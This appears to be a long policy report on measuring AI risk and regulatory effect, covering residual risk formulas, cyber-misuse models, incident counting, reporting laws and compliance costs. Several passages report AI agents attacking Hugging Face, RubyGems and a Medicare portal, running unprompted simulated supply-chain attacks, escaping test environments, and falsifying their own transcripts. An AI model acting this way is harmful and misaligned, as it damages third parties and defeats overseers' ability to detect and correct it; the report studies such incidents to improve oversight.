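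Attackers can respond to safeguards as well. If the people whose attacks fail keep trying and attempts triple to 150 a year, expected harm with two independent safeguards is $300 million instead of $100 million. If they give up and turn to another crime, expected harm in this scenario falls, but the country may be no safer.

### A single figure for all the controls

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) gives a shorter formula for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In it, κ (kappa) is the share of risk that all the controls together remove.

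Residual risk = (1 − κ) × the agent's risk before controls

κ = 1 − (incidents after ÷ incidents before)

In Dixon's example, a human approval process cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the risk remains. For the hospital attacks, κ would be 0.9 if the two safeguards were independent and 0.8 if they overlapped completely. Good incident counts have an advantage over multiplying separate test results because they already reflect how the safeguards work together, so an evaluator wouldn't need to know how much the two overlap.

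This estimate assumes that nothing else changed between the two counts, such as the number of tasks the agent performed. It also assumes that the incidents the control prevented were as harmful as those it missed. Suppose 80 of the 100 incidents cost $10,000 each and the other 20 cost $1 million each. A control that stopped only the $10,000 incidents would score 0.8, but total losses would fall by only about 4%, from $20.8 million to $20 million.

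The method also depends on having past incidents to count. For a disaster that has never happened, the formula divides zero by zero. Dixon suggests combining several kinds of risk by weighting each by its past losses, but a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet would then get a weight of zero.

The starting figure in Dixon's formula multiplies the agent's uncertainty by a measure of how abruptly its beliefs change and by the average loss in bad cases, so it also differs from the expected harm in the hospital table. A completely certain agent would score zero, even though Dixon warns that a confident agent with a wrong picture of the world can be high risk. Dixon presents this link to governance as preliminary, and the experiment concerns a portfolio of American shares. The incident formula could still be useful for frequent, similar errors if the evaluator starts from an ordinary estimate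 of expected harm.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), most structured scenario work in AI safety has gone into safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a given use. A safety case can be persuasive without estimating expected harm. Researchers have begun to build scenario models with real inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, combines scenarios with estimates of probability and damage.

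The fullest application so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable hackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The paper uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to set a baseline with little or no use of AI.

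To find the probability of success, they divided each attack into the steps listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They asked how likely each step was to succeed given that the previous one had. The second safeguard in the hospital example needed the same correction.

To connect these estimates to what AI can do, the team used two collections of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Each expert had to supply 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, which could take weeks or months, so for the other scenarios the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.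 One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the yearly loss. Each draw took all its values from a single expert. An expert who expects more attackers may also expect more damage, and mixing the experts' values would have hidden that link.

AI at the level available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could solve all the tasks raised them much further. None of the four factors consistently drove the increase. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The fall therefore doesn't show that AI makes espionage less harmful.

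In the ransomware scenario, the risk estimate also depended heavily on who supplied the inputs. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. After the inputs were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

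These figures are closer to inherent risk than to residual risk, because the risk models assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. An evaluator would still have to estimate how many attacks the developer's filters and account bans prevent. The lower estimate is also based on the level of AI from a year ago.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems in the field, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption the paper calls "rarely justified". Checking it gets harder as a model grows, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Murray and colleagues used a simple version. A fuller one can include the defenders' safeguards,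 but standard networks can't represent loops, such as attackers adapting to a defence and defenders adapting in turn.

Past incidents could be used to check any of these models, but sources often disagree about the damage, and vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks made without AI, which serve as the baseline, to become harder to find as hackers build AI into their everyday work.

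### What nuclear regulators do with the numbers

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, since they couldn't wait for enough reactor accidents to calculate a rate. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the method's first large-scale use. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a coolant leak, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

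Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face from other causes. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer. Engineers can't observe such small risks directly, so the Commission also uses a benchmark of about one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average.

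Regulators use these estimates to find a plant's weak points and to judge whether a proposed change would add too much risk. They still require physical barriers and backup systems, so a plant can't use a low risk estimate to justify removing all of them.

AI lacks several of the conditions needed to estimate residual risk by the classical method. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail and know its components and operating limits well. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, and its internal decisions are hard to inspect. Its abilities can also change quickly, and the harm depends heavily on what people do with it. Hackers, unlike a failing pump, study the safety system and look for a way around it.

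AI also has no agreed equivalent of core damage, an intermediate event that specialists can both estimate from its causes and connect to deaths. The paper describes one adaptation of the nuclear method that gives bands of risk instead of single probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. It seems reasonable for an AI regulator to borrow that adaptation, but a goal as precise as the nuclear one would be much harder to defend.

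### Results with the safeguards off

People can easily mistake a test of inherent risk for an estimate of the danger to the public. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to attack, and the targets were outside the limits of its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs.

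The tests ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or activity) switched off, so the results describe inherent risk. If the classifiers stopped a hypothetical 95% of these attacks, about 1.5% of runs would still end in one. To convert that rate per simulated run into a yearly loss, an evaluator would need to know how often people give the model similar tasks, whether the attacks would work on real networks, and how much damage they would do.

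The difference between inherent and residual risk matters when judging a regime over time. The rules act mainly on the safeguards, so inherent risk can rise several-fold between one model and the next even while the rules are working well. An evaluator who looked only at tests with the safeguards off would blame the regime for an increase in risk caused by more capable models.

Verbal ratings cause a different problem because they are too vague to calculate with. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, describe some risks as "low" or "very low". A reader first has to check whether the rating refers to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards. Even then, "very low" could mean one chance in 1,000 or one in a million, so the reader can't subtract it from "low" to find out how much harm a safeguard averted.

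Such ratings can still rank risks if the company uses the words consistently. In 2024 Kasirzadeh asked whether different evaluators would assign the same model to the same one of Anthropic's numbered safety levels. A regulator could make the words more useful by requiring each company to attach a range of probabilities and losses to them.

### How an average can hide a catastrophe

With two independent safeguards, the hospital example leaves one successful attack every five years, at an average cost of $500 million. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks would cost about $101 million and the other $40 billion. The average is still $500 million and the residual risk $100 million a year. But the $40 billion attack, which would happen about once in 500 years, accounts for 80% of that risk. A new rule that stopped all the $101 million attacks would cut the number of successful attacks by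 99% but the expected harm by only 20%.

Finance has standard measures for this, which Dixon applies to AI agents. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses would stay within in at least 95% of years. Here it is about $101 million, which doesn't reflect the catastrophe. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, which here is about $1.7 billion.

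The evaluator can also report the probability that harm will exceed a fixed threshold. California's frontier law, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the example, the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is about 0.2%. Seeing this figure beside the $100 million average would give a legislature a much better idea of the risk it was accepting.

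The human experts' estimates in the ransomware study followed a similar pattern. The average increase in risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so reporting only a typical outcome would have missed much of the risk.

The estimate depends most on how often a successful attack causes an extreme loss, which is also the part with the least evidence. If only one successful attack in 1,000 cost $40 billion, instead of one in 100, the residual risk would fall from $100 million to about $28 million a year, but nobody would have enough data to tell which rate was right.

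### The charge of false precision

Critics can fairly ask whether anyone should publish such numbers. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that for some AI technologies, nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. Fry also argues that risk calculations reflect judgements about whose interests matter most. In the hospital example, someone had to decide what to include in the $500 million, and might have counted ransom payments but left out the distress of patients whose records the hackers published. Kasirzadeh adds that companies have set thresholds for catastrophe without rigorous justification, and that a company could argue for a higher threshold to escape stricter rules.

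The critics are partly right. Suppose the evaluator estimates 20 to 100 attempts a year, a 1% to 10% chance that each succeeds, and a loss of $100 million to $2 billion from each success. None of these ranges is absurd, but together they put inherent risk anywhere from $20 million to $20 billion a year. The extremes are unlikely, since they require every input to be at its lowest or highest. Still, reporting only "$1 billion" would leave out most of the evaluator's uncertainty.

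Murray and colleagues reply that experts can see where they disagree when they give specific numbers, but not when they use a word like "moderate". Some comparisons also hold when the size of the inherent risk is uncertain. If strict rules leave 10% of the inherent risk and light rules leave 20%, the strict rules leave half as much risk whether the inherent risk is $20 million or $20 billion, because the attackers and possible losses are the same under both.

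The ranking doesn't show whether the strict rules are worth their cost. They avert an extra 10% of the inherent risk, which could be anything from $2 million to $2 billion a year. If they cost $50 million a year more than the light rules, they are worth it only when the inherent risk is above $500 million a year, so officials can debate whether the risk is that high.

This ranking could also be wrong, because it depends on the 10% and 20% figures, which come from tests of safeguards that may overlap. It would be much weaker if the two regimes dealt with different kinds of harm. The espionage result in the cyber study shows that a flaw in the estimates can reverse even the direction of an effect.

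The critics' case is strongest when a government uses one of these figures to declare a system safe. If the limit on remaining harm is $500 million a year, the strict rules meet it on the best estimate of $100 million, but the full range runs from $2 million to $2 billion and covers only the attacks that someone thought to put in the model.

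## Counting harm after deployment

Estimates of residual risk are forecasts. Once people are using an AI system, an evaluator can also count the harm it does, but the raw count is hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that affect the count: how often the system does harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If reports double, a change in any of the three could be the cause.

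To get an outcome measure, the evaluator has to define what counts as an incident, weight incidents by severity, find the exposure, divide the weighted total by the exposure to get a rate, and correct for unreported incidents.

### Self-driving cars

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes self-driving cars as the one AI domain where measuring exposure is mostly not a problem, because companies must report crashes and regulators can find out how far the cars have driven. The latest comparison comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

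Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers depend heavily on what counts as a crash. Operators of driverless cars must report any contact that causes damage or injury, while a crash between human drivers usually enters the records only if the police file a report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour, which usually means a scratch or a dent. Comparing all recorded collisions would therefore count scrapes against Waymo that human drivers rarely report. Waymo's main comparison uses only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

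| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

These crashes would look like a growing problem if we ignored mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, close to today's figure. At the current rate, Waymo would have about five injury crashes in 7.1 million miles and about 180 in 271.3 million, nearly forty times as many with no increase in risk per mile.

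The groups being compared also have to have the same kind of exposure. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could change its crash rate just by moving cars from one city to the other. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to correct for under-reporting, because the federal road-safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, though it thinks human drivers probably under-report those crashes too.

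The average human driver may be the wrong comparison, since new cars with human drivers also have better safety equipment than old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, and the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when compared with drivers of the latest models.

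Waymo produced the main comparison itself, but it identifies the public crash reports it used so other researchers can repeat the work. The human benchmark excludes freeways. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on about three Waymo crashes against 58 expected, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this count until it has the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

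To total the harm across these rows, the evaluator needs severity weights. Suppose a regulator values a minor injury at $10,000, a serious injury at $1 million and a death at $10 million. In one year there are 200 minor injuries, 20 serious injuries and two deaths, for a total harm of $42 million. In the next there are 300 minor injuries, 12 serious injuries and one death, for a total of $25 million. Casualties have risen by 41%, but harm has fallen by about 40%. The regulator should set the weights before it sees the results, and publish the separate counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

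Researchers who lack mileage data can still compare types of crash, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but the comparison doesn't measure crash rates and is easy to misread. In Waymo's data, human drivers would have had about 169 rear-end injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 88. Waymo's rate was 48% lower, but these crashes made up nearly half of its total, compared with about a sixth of the human total, because other kinds of crash fell much further.

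### When more incidents come to light

New safety rules often include a duty to report incidents, so the share of incidents reported is likely to change just when an evaluator wants to compare the periods before and after the rules took effect. If the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 80 while the share reported rises from 30% to 60%, the number of reported incidents rises from 30 to 48.

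| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 48 |

The official figures show a 60% increase, although harm has fallen by 20%. An opponent of the regime could quote the increase accurately.

The correction is simple if the evaluator knows the share reported.

True incidents = recorded incidents ÷ share reported = 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80

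One way to estimate the share of incidents the regulator catches is to compare its list with one compiled independently. If hospitals recorded 40 of the year's incidents, and 24 of those are also among the regulator's 48, the regulator seems to be catching 60%. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Serious incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the regulator's coverage look better than it is and the estimated total number of incidents too low.

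Reporting rules can also change partway through a data series. Waymo (2025) notes that an amendment to the federal crash-reporting order took effect after 16 June 2025. Anyone plotting reports across that date has to check whether a rise or fall came from a change in crashes or from the new reporting rules.

Reporting delays cause a similar error in the most recent counts. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving incidents that reached the AI Incident Database between 2014 and early 2025. The database is public and based mainly on news stories, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. An evaluator who counted the most recent six months of incidents from such a source would probably find a fall that would disappear as later reports came in.

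### Deepfakes, hiring and hospitals

For most other uses of AI, nobody knows the exposure. Santoro asks what should count as exposure for deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. It could be the number of files made, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm. No registry records any of these. A rise in reported deepfake fraud could mean more fraud per fake, more fakes, better detection or more press attention.

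To measure discrimination in hiring, an evaluator needs the number of individual decisions that AI influenced, but employers don't have to disclose that number and vendors don't report it. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether ten complaints came from 10,000 decisions or 10 million. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report, which says that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants and that over 90% of employers with such software use it for a first cut. These figures count employers rather than decisions about applicants.

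Abraham and colleagues tried to fill the gap for deepfakes with a proxy for use. They counted the stars given to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved each star's weight every two years. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention. The method is ingenious, but a star records a programmer's interest, and a fraudster who makes 1,000 fakes with one program may never star it. If use grows faster than stars, the estimated rate of harm will rise even if each fake is no more likely to hurt anyone.

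The paper concludes that current reporting doesn't allow an exact estimate of risk. It proposes that panels of experts use the data to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, from no recorded cases, through rapid expansion, to "rare and mitigated". Governments could use these phases to decide where to look first, but the phases would be of little use for choosing between two regimes, because they don't give an amount of harm to weigh against each regime's costs.

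People want such verdicts even when the data are weak. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a study.

Hospitals could measure exposure better, but they would first have to choose a unit. Santoro lists three candidates: each output an AI system produces, each decision a clinician makes in response to its recommendation, and each patient encounter in which a system is active. In an invented example, the same 20 injuries in a year might be 20 per million outputs, 4 per 10,000 decisions or 2 per 1,000 encounters.

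If the software started producing twice as many background outputs that no clinician read, injuries per output would halve, but no patient would be safer. Decisions are harder to inflate and closer to the point where AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't yet mark them, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. He also wants the figures broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because a low average injury rate can hide a high rate in one group.

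### The Commission's 3,791 incidents

The EU has already used incident data to review the AI Act. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, is the first yearly review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. Officials consulted member states and the public, and analysed 3,791 incidents that the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The monitor uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news reports.

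The officials sorted all the incidents into six categories.

| Category | Share given | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope | Almost half, including incidents that other EU law covers sufficiently | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses |
| Probably covered by rules for AI in regulated products | About 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Probably covered by transparency duties | "Part" | Deepfakes without a watermark or label |
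| Hypothetical risks that had caused no harm | "Some" | None given |
| Possibly covered by the list of banned practices | About two-thirds of the 30% selected for closer study | Sexual deepfakes, scams, emotion recognition at work |
| Possibly covered by the high-risk list | About one-third of that 30% | Facial recognition by police, CV scanning, fraud checks on people receiving housing benefits |

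The 30% comes to roughly 1,100 incidents. About 760 of these involved practices that were banned or might deserve a ban, and about 380 involved high-risk areas. Subtracting the reported shares leaves a little over a tenth of the total for the two categories without a figure.

The Commission deliberately used phrases such as "substantial part" and "small part" instead of more precise proportions, because the monitor publishes only brief summaries. These often don't contain enough detail to judge an incident or assign it to the right legal category. The Commission also warned that the databases are incomplete and unverified, and that many incidents happened outside Europe. This restraint seems right, because a figure like 19.7% would have made the classification look much more reliable than it was.

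The exercise helped officials find gaps in the law. They concluded that the existing bans did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. The amending law of July 2026 added a ban on these systems, which will apply from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission also marked financial scams and political disinformation for further monitoring.

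The same data would be nearly useless for measuring whether the Act reduces harm. The review has no exposure figures or severity weights, and the bans applied for only the last four of the 17 months it covers, before the rules for enforcing them took effect. The Commission also expects the incidents covered by the product rules and the transparency duties to be "mitigated" once those rules apply. An evaluator would need to test that assumption, because a rule can cover deepfakes without stopping people from making them.

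### How many incidents are enough

Even perfect records may contain too few events to support a conclusion. Suppose ten advanced models have each been in use for three years without a catastrophe, a total of 30 model-years. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per model-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* model-years is e^(−λn). At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with the record is the one that would produce no catastrophes in 30 model-years only 5% of the time.

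e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ *n* = 3 ÷ 30 = 10% a year

By the statistical rule of three, 30 model-years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10% a year, which nobody would accept. If the true rate were 2% a year, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 300 model-years without a catastrophe, and 0.1% would take 3,000. In practice the evidence is weaker, because new models differ from old ones and several models may share a flaw, so ten models don't provide ten independent tests.

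For more common harms, an evaluator can compare rates before and after regulation, but this also takes more events than people tend to expect. Suppose a regime halves the rate of one type of incident, and the evaluator observes equal exposure before and after. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual 5% two-sided test.

Random counts of independent events vary more when the average is higher, which complicates the comparison. Taking square roots removes most of that problem, because the square root of such a count has a variance of about ¼ whatever the average. The difference between two square roots then has a variance of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The test requires a gap of 1.96 standard deviations, and 80% power adds another 0.84. If the expected count is *m* before and *m*/2 after, the evaluator needs:

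√*m* − √(*m*/2) = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.71 ≈ 1.98

The left side equals 0.293 × √*m*, so √*m* is about 6.76 and *m* is about 46. The evaluator therefore needs about 46 expected events before the regime and 23 after. An approximation based on the logarithm of the ratio gives 49 and 25. For an incident that happens five times a year, that means more than nine years of data both before and after the regime begins.

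Detecting smaller improvements takes far more events. A 20% fall takes about 352 events before and 282 after. In the reporting example, where true incidents fell from 100 to 80, an evaluator with complete records would detect the improvement only about a third of the time. A finding of "no significant change" in such a case would be very weak evidence about the regime's effect, and a significant fall would not by itself show that the rules had caused it.

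### What developers have to report

The quality of future incident counts depends partly on the reporting duties in current law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that the main weakness is the definition of "serious incident", which legislators wrote for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

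Read literally, the definition misses many cyberattacks. OpenAI's models caused no physical damage when they broke into Hugging Face, which is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The only remaining category is harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and its Code of Practice include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the duty applies to models that a developer uses only internally.

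California's law, also known as SB 53, has four categories of "critical safety incident", each with a demanding condition.

| Event | Condition for reporting |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
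| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | The behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A foreign government could steal a model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt. LawAI also objects that a developer can't apply the fourth condition with any confidence. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, so a smaller model could do the same damage without triggering a report.

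Incident reports under SB 53 contain little information. The developer has to say when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in internal use, and describe the incident in "short and plain" terms. The state's emergency office can't use the law to demand a technical investigation, and the public sees only a yearly summary. An evaluator would struggle to weight these incidents by severity, let alone determine the exposure.

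California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes. LawAI wants developers to report stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from its controls whether or not harm follows. That would produce better data but also make the number of reports jump in the first year. Officials could avoid misreading the jump by marking which reports would have qualified under the old definition.

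### Who noticed the breaches of 2026

A developer can report only incidents that someone has noticed. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, similarly describes the attack as going unnoticed for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

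OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office. LawAI compares it with two others that came to light later, although they happened earlier.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a software registry, with packages, some built to steal credentials | May 2026 | After the Hugging Face disclosure, so at least six weeks later | No |
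| Breach of the Medicare portal, an Australian government health site | June 2026 | After the Hugging Face disclosure, so at least two weeks later | OpenAI has not said |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July | Yes |

Three cases are too few to establish a reporting rate, but they show that a count from a single source could be misleading. A register of reports to the AI Office would include the Hugging Face case, omit RubyGems and possibly omit Medicare. An evaluator who stopped counting on 30 June might have recorded no incidents for the quarter, although at least two occurred in it.

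As a technology company, Hugging Face was also able to recognise an attack on its own systems. A small charity or a local clinic might never have noticed one. The developer's logs may not reveal such an attack either, because LawAI reports that some of the agents falsified their own transcripts. To find unreported incidents, an investigator may therefore need network records that the model cannot alter.

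### Near misses and independent checks

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent escaping its test environment but being stopped by a second barrier. LawAI wants developers to report near misses too, which would partly make up for the shortage of data. If harmful break-ins happen twice a year and near misses 40 times a year, it takes 23 years to collect 46 break-ins but only about 14 months to collect 46 near misses.

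Near misses can rise because safety has improved. Suppose agents try to escape 100 times a year. Ten attempts cause harm, and barriers stop the other 90, which count as near misses. After the developer improves monitoring, only two attempts cause harm and barriers stop 98. Near misses have risen by 9% even though harm has fallen by 80%. A regulator that punished the increase would discourage reporting and monitoring. Regulators would learn more from the total number of attempts and the share that caused harm, which fell from 10% to 2%.

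Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about an event that nobody outside the company saw. Aviation addresses this by protecting people from sanctions when they report, and LawAI suggests that the AI Office could offer developers a milder version. Such protection would probably provide better data to learn from, but it would also change the reporting rate, so near misses are better as a supplement to a count of actual harm than as a replacement.

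Esmer and Ozel's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (November 2026) proposed a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. A common standard would let officials compare companies, which is impossible if one developer counts every escape from a test environment and another counts only those that cause damage. Independent verification would address the conflict of interest when a company reports on itself. The Hugging Face case is a precedent, since two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a report on what happened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

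Checking the reports that companies submit would miss any incidents they left out. A verifier with access to the underlying records could instead examine a random sample of agent runs. Suppose a developer reports 300 incidents in 100,000 runs, and the verifier finds six in a sample of 1,000. That implies about 600 incidents in all, so the developer reported about half of them. The verifier also learns the exposure, meaning the total number of runs, because drawing a random sample requires knowing it.

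But with only six incidents, the 95% range for the total is about 220 to 1,300, so the developer might be reporting all incidents or fewer than a quarter. With 10,000 runs and 60 incidents, the range narrows to about 460 to 770, enough to show that the developer is leaving out at least a third.

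## Measuring what regulation costs and what relaxing it saves

All four decision rules also need a figure for *C*, the regime's cost to firms and government. Cost estimates for a single rule can differ by a factor of ten, even though costs look easier to measure than harm because firms keep accounts in money. A government can also announce large savings before anyone has checked the effect on safety.

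### Five kinds of cost

People often quote a single total for what a rule costs, which can hide very different things.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Writing and filing a safety report | The firm |
| Substantive safety work | Testing a model, including the computing power, and fixing the faults | The firm |
| Delay | A finished product waits for an assessor | The firm, and users who go without |
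| Forgone products | A start-up abandons a hiring tool | Its founders and would-be customers |
| The regulator's own budget | Inspectors' salaries | Taxpayers |

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives examples of most of these from other fields. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported in 2014 that an environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took 1,675 days on average. If the delayed project would have earned a hypothetical $10 million a year, the wait would have cost its owner about $46 million, far more than the document.

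Forgone products are harder to find because the firms that would have made them may no longer exist to answer a survey. Janßen and colleagues, whom O'Keefe and Frazier cite, estimated that Europe's data-protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit to consumers by about a third. An evaluator would still have to subtract from that loss any harm those apps would have done to privacy.

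Paperwork and safety work need separate figures because governments tend to set targets for cutting paperwork. Suppose a developer spends €20,000 on reports and €300,000 on testing, and loses €100,000 to a delay. A government that halves the paperwork can announce a 50% cut in administrative burden, although the developer's total cost has fallen by only 2.4%. Halving the testing would save the developer €150,000, but testing is also how the regime prevents harm.

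Deaths from delay already belong in the residual risk, so the evaluator shouldn't count them again as a cost.

### Hours, wages, firms and frequency

The usual way to measure the cost of paperwork is the standard cost model, which Dutch officials developed and many European governments use. If 2,000 firms must each file four reports a year, and each report takes ten hours of work at €50 an hour, the estimated cost is €4 million a year.

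Yearly cost = 10 hours × €50 × 2,000 firms × 4 reports = €4 million

If 30% of the firms would have written the same reports anyway, the rule adds only €2.8 million in costs. Errors in the estimated hours and number of firms also multiply, so if each report really takes 20 hours and the rule covers 3,000 firms, the cost is €12 million.

The European Commission used this method when it proposed to stop making firms register certain AI systems in an EU database. These are systems in high-risk areas that the developer has judged not to be high-risk, for example because they only do preparatory tasks. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) assumes that registration takes each firm 2.5 hours, at €40 an hour. It starts with 222,750 firms that use AI and assumes that a third of them also develop it, that 10% of those developers have systems in high-risk areas, and that 20% of those could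 claim the exemption. This gives 1,485 firms and a saving of €148,500 a year.

The hours and wages are reasonable guesses, but the number of firms depends on three successive assumed percentages. An error matters little when the estimated saving is €148,500, but it would matter much more if the same chain of assumptions were used to estimate the cost of an expensive duty.

### Rival estimates for the AI Act

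When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a company that follows standard business procedures at most about €10,000 per high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. It put the maximum total for all developers at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

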